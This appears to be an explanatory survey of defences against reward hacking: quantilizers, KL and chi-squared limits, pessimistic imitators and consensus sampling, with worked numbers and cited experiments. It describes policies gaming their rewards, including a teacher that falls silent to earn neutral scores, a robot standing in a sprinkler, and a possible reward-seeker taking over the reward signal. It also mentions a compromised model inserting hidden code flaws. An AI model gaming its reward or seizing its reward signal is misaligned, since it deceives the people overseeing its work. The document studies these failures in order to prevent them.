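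Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. An action can be chosen only if it appears among the n draws, so its probability rises by at most a factor of n. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this method on models that control robots and found that as n grew, it increasingly selected actions with overestimated scores. With 75 candidates, spreading the choice over several high-scoring ones, much as a quantilizer does, raised the rate of safe task completion about 8 to 9 percentage points above the original policy's 43.8%. Spreading it too widely lost most of that gain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of answers that are unusual for the model.

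### One nat compared with the top 1%

A KL budget, which is a fixed limit on the divergence from the anchor, protects much less against rare disasters. Suppose an action has probability p under the anchor and the policy raises it to P, leaving all other actions in their original proportions. The divergence is then

P · ln( P / p ) + (1 − P) · ln( (1 − P) / (1 − p) )

For a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance, setting P to 9.5% makes the first term 0.095 × ln(95,000), or 1.09, and the second 0.905 × ln(0.905), or −0.09, for a total of 1 nat. The table gives the highest probability that each scheme allows for this disaster and for an excellent action, like move 37, that people take one time in 10,000.

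| Limit on the policy | Disaster, 1 in 1,000,000 | Excellent action, 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| KL budget of 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| KL budget of 1 nat | 9.5% | 15.5% |
| KL budget of 10 nats | 76% | 100% |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01% | 1% | 100% |

A policy allowed 1 nat of divergence from human behavior can make the disaster 95,000 times as likely but the excellent action only 1,550 times as likely, because the penalty grows slowly with rarity. A quantilizer with q at 1% multiplies both probabilities by at most 100. Its divergence from human behavior, ln(1/q), may still be 4.6 nats. The quantilizer protects against the disaster because it spreads that divergence over many actions and can't concentrate it on one.

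This protection limits the quantilizer to taking the excellent action at most 1% of the time. Always taking it would require a q of 1 in 10,000, which would raise the limit on the disaster's probability to 1%. A KL budget allows much more use of a rare good action but relies on the reward never ranking a disaster highest. Suppose the disaster does 1,000 times as much harm as the excellent action does good. If the policy used its whole budget of 1 nat on whichever of the two the reward ranked higher, it would do more good than harm on average only if the reward were wrong less than about once in 600 cases. With the quantilizer at 1%, the reward could be wrong about once in ten cases.

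The quantilizer's bound is relative to human behavior, so it gives little protection where people often do serious harm. If one human decision in 100 causes an accident, a limit of 100 times that rate would allow an accident on every decision. *When to use quantilization* defends the approach by arguing that designers may forget some possible failures when they write a reward, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

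MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. If a disaster takes three steps, and people take each one once in 100 times, the whole sequence has a one-in-a-million chance. But a program that applies a 1% quantilizer separately at each step could complete it every time. Choosing among whole plans restores the bound, but q then limits the entire plan, and a long plan that is excellent throughout may be extremely rare among human plans.

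### When the anchor is only an imitation

These calculations treat h as what people would do. In practice, h is usually a network trained to predict what they would do. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difference can remove the protection.

If a person would never take some action but the imitator gives it a 1% chance, the error adds only 0.01 nats to D(person‖imitator), the divergence that imitation training reduces. A learner anchored to the imitator can then take the action every time while diverging from the imitator by 4.6 nats, even though its divergence from the person is infinite. A quantilizer has the same weakness, since its harm is limited to 1/q times the imitator's, not the person's.

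A careful imitator has to leave some probability on such actions in new situations because it doesn't have the data to rule them out. The main theorem by Cohen and colleagues describes how a reward-seeking policy could exploit this. It assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives each a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its program length in bits. The proof pairs each hypothesis with a twin:

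- The original says that people behave in a certain way.
- The twin says that they behave in exactly that way until some event E happens for the first time, and pursue the reward as effectively as possible from then on.

The twin's program needs some extra bits to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good policy. With 20 extra bits, its weight is about a millionth of the original's. The two make identical predictions until E happens, so earlier data can't change this ratio. When E happens, the imitator still assigns a probability of about one in a million to people becoming reward maximizers. A learner that acts this way incurs a total penalty of at most 20 × ln(2), or 13.9 nats, however long it runs. The figure of 20 bits is invented, and a realistic description could be much longer.

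More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet road conditions that are missing from enormous datasets. Designers would have to set a KL budget tight enough to exclude the twin's policy, and collecting more data would barely let them loosen it.

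Whether the policy will be harmful depends on an assumption beyond the theorem, that the reward is flawed enough for near-maximal reward to be dangerous. This could be true if, for instance, the surest way to get such reward is to take control of the reward signal. The theorem also concerns an ideal imitator that no real program can run, but Cohen and colleagues argue that a problem for such careful reasoning should still worry people building ever more careful predictors.

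They also show that switching to total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, would be worse. A 10% limit on this distance lets the policy move 10% of its probability to the highest-reward action, however rarely the anchor takes that action, even if the anchor is a perfect copy of a trusted person. A limit on KL divergence still rules out actions the anchor would never take.

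### A teacher that stopped talking

To test whether real language models have this weakness, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in a conversation with a student. Mixtral, an open-weight language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and served as the teacher's anchor. A second model set the reward by scoring how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the policy's design capped its total KL divergence from the anchor at 10 or 20 nats.

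With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget in the first few turns. After that, staying silent used almost none, because the anchor assigned high probability to a silent conversation staying silent. With 10 nats, the teacher could stay silent only part of the time.

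GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and usually preferred the teacher with the smaller budget:

| Smaller budget and larger budget | Smaller judged better | Smaller judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained anchor and 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Untrained anchor and 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats and 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Ten nats is a realistic budget for a chatbot, since the summarizing policy that Xu and colleagues trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty diverged by about that much. Dividing the budget by the number of tokens can make it look safer than it is. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without raising the total budget, the share of empty messages stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, even though the divergence per token was lower.

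If the anchor predicted people perfectly, a policy within 10 nats of it could always behave a certain way only if at least one in about 22,000 human conversations went that way. The researchers consider it implausible that so many teachers in the training data repeatedly met a student's remarks with silence. They therefore think the policy was further from real people than from the anchor, but they didn't measure this. The experiment also doesn't test the theorem's assumption that reward-seeking itself is simple to describe, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. And with a reward this crude, even a perfect human anchor might not have produced a good teacher.

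### An imitator that assumes the least

Cohen and colleagues propose anchoring to a pessimistic imitator instead, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had developed in 2022. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two hypotheses remain about what a driver would do when a box falls onto the road:

| | Brake | Swerve | Continue |
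|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Hypothesis B | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The last row adds up to 60%, and the imitator asks a person for help the other 40% of the time. If either hypothesis is correct, the pessimistic probability of each action is no higher than the driver's. Lowering the anchor's probabilities can only increase a policy's divergence from it, so any policy within a KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is also within that budget of the driver. The policy therefore can't do anything the driver would never do. The guarantee fails if the true hypothesis drops out of the set, but designers can make this as unlikely as they want by keeping less probable hypotheses in the set.

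The drawback is that the policy may have no permitted action. If the driver always braked under hypothesis A and always swerved under hypothesis B, every entry in the last row would be zero. The system would have to wait for a person, which may not be possible when a box is falling onto the road. A larger set of hypotheses makes the imitator safer but leaves it without a permitted action more often.

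Requests for help do become rarer. The 2022 work proved that the cubed probabilities of asking, summed over infinitely many steps, have a finite total. A probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this and would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million decisions. That rate might be acceptable for an office assistant, but not for a driverless car.

Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but are reluctant to rely on such a group where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the models may miss the same possibility.

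*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that a computer can run. It draws an answer from one of several models at random and tends to accept it only if enough of the others also give it a high probability. If it accepts nothing after R attempts, it abstains. Designers set s, the number of models they expect to be safe, but don't need to know which ones. The chance of a harmful answer is then at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

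Suppose two of three models are safe and each has a one-in-a-million chance of writing code with a hidden flaw, while a compromised third model writes it half the time. With R at 10, the chance of getting that code is at most 1 in 100,000. A brilliant answer that only one model can find is just as unlikely to be accepted, and Kalai and colleagues accept this because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. The method also abstains often when the models' answers overlap very little, which may be the case even for harmless language models. With ten attempts, it abstains 11% of the time if each attempt has a 20% chance of acceptance, and 90% of the time if each has a 1% chance.

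### Can a cautious agent do better than its mentor?

Pessimism doesn't have to limit a system to human performance. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) studied an idealized agent that is pessimistic about the world rather than about what a person would do. The agent takes the most probable models of the world, adding models until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, such as 95%, and picks the policy with the best worst-case result among them. It lets a human mentor choose when the mentor seems likely to do much better or when the worst case is zero for every policy.

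In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the chance that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The agent learns to pick heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an unprecedented event, unless the mentor chooses the action. The proof again uses twins. For every such event within a chosen limit of computational complexity, the agent's possible worlds include a twin that is identical to the real world until the event happens and then gives no reward forever. Experience can't rule out the twin beforehand, so an agent pessimistic enough to consider it will avoid the event. The required pessimism can be extreme. If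 the twin starts with one millionth of the agent's belief, the proof guarantees 99% safety only if the agent considers worlds that together hold all but one hundred-millionth of its belief.

The agent therefore improves on its mentor mainly by choosing more consistently among things the mentor might do. It could learn to rely on a move the mentor plays one time in 10,000, but if the mentor would never play the move, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't either. A computer can run this agent only when the set of possible worlds is very simple.

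In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that the guarantee of mentor-level performance compares the agent with the mentor from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent that has crashed the car therefore counts as a success if the mentor couldn't do any better with the wreck. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the two from the same starting point. Their agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations, and they prove that its average shortfall and its rate of requests both shrink toward zero, even when some mistakes are permanent.

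This result requires that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones, and learning can be very slow when situations differ in many ways. If it takes ten numbers to describe a situation, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about 4 million times as many steps. The shortfall is also measured against the mentor's performance, not the best possible. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kosoy in which an agent eventually reaches the best possible performance if there are finitely many situations and the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

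### When a better proxy score guarantees a better result

A policy can avoid disaster and still be no more useful than the people it imitates. Laidlaw and colleagues worked out when an anchored policy is certain to earn more true reward than its anchor. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r in the situations and actions that the anchor policy encounters. They then measure how far the new policy has moved with the chi-squared divergence:

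χ² = Σ m(s, a) · ( m(s, a) / b(s, a) − 1 )

Here m(s, a) is the share of time that the new policy spends in situation s taking action a, with later steps counting for less, and b(s, a) is the same share for the anchor. The true reward is certain to rise if

gain in proxy reward > √( (1 − r²) · χ² )

where the gain is in standard deviations of the proxy under the anchor.

The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward plus an error. With both rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the error has a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving a distance χ² from the anchor can change the average of any quantity by at most the square root of the product of its variance and χ². The error can therefore add at most √((1 − r²)χ²) to the average proxy reward, and any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

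With r at 0.6 and χ² at 0.25, the error can contribute at most 0.4 standard deviations. If the proxy reward rises by 0.45, the true reward rises by at least 0.05/0.6, or 0.08 standard deviations. If the proxy rises by 0.35, the true reward may rise or fall. Laidlaw and colleagues give examples in which a real improvement exists but no policy meets the condition. The guarantee also doesn't cover any policy that visits a situation the anchor never visits.

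Chi-squared divergence penalizes rare actions much more than KL divergence does, as the CQL penalty does in offline learning. A χ² limit of 1 would cap the probability of the one-in-a-million disaster at about 0.1% and that of the excellent one-in-10,000 action at about 1%. A 1% quantilizer would allow the excellent action about as often, but the disaster only a tenth as often.

The measure also covers the situations a policy gets into, because small changes in behavior can add up. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the anchor at each step stayed close to it by the usual measure, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. This problem doesn't arise with a single chatbot reply, because the policy's choices don't affect which prompt comes next.

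Laidlaw and colleagues tested this penalty against the usual KL penalty on actions. The table shows how much of the possible improvement each achieved, on a scale from the anchor's true reward (0%) to that of a policy trained on the true reward (100%). In the tomato task, a robot waters plants but can also raise its proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, which makes every plant look watered.

| Task | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
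|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 70% | 84% |
| Pandemic | 1% | 11% |
| Insulin | −3% | 86% |
| Tomatoes | 18% | 124% |

In the insulin task, measuring distance differently recovered nearly all the performance that the KL penalty had suppressed, so most of that loss could be avoided while keeping the anchor. In the pandemic task, most of the loss remained. The figure above 100% means that training on the true reward hadn't found the best policy. For chatbots, the χ² penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Each result uses the penalty strength that earned the most true reward, and a designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't identify that strength.

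*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tested this method and found that the original program undertrained the second network, which estimates how far the policy has moved. As a result, in some tasks the policies still reached situations that the anchor never visited, where the guarantee doesn't apply. Training the network longer greatly reduced the problem.

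Liu and colleagues also calculated the exact worst case over all true rewards with the assumed correlation. In the example with a proxy gain of 0.45, this raises the guarantee from 0.083 to 0.096 standard deviations. Both formulas require the same proxy gain to guarantee any improvement. The policies they trained to maximize reward in the exact worst case did better in that case and remained competitive on the actual true reward.

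Both methods require designers to guess the correlation r, and Liu and colleagues say that no principled way to choose it exists yet. They tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. At a given distance from the anchor, the proxy gain can't exceed √χ². If r is 0.9, the proxy gain must exceed 44% of that maximum before the true reward is certain to rise, and if r is 0.3, it must exceed 95%. A designer who assumes 0.9 when the real figure is 0.3 could therefore approve a policy that does worse than the people it was anchored to.
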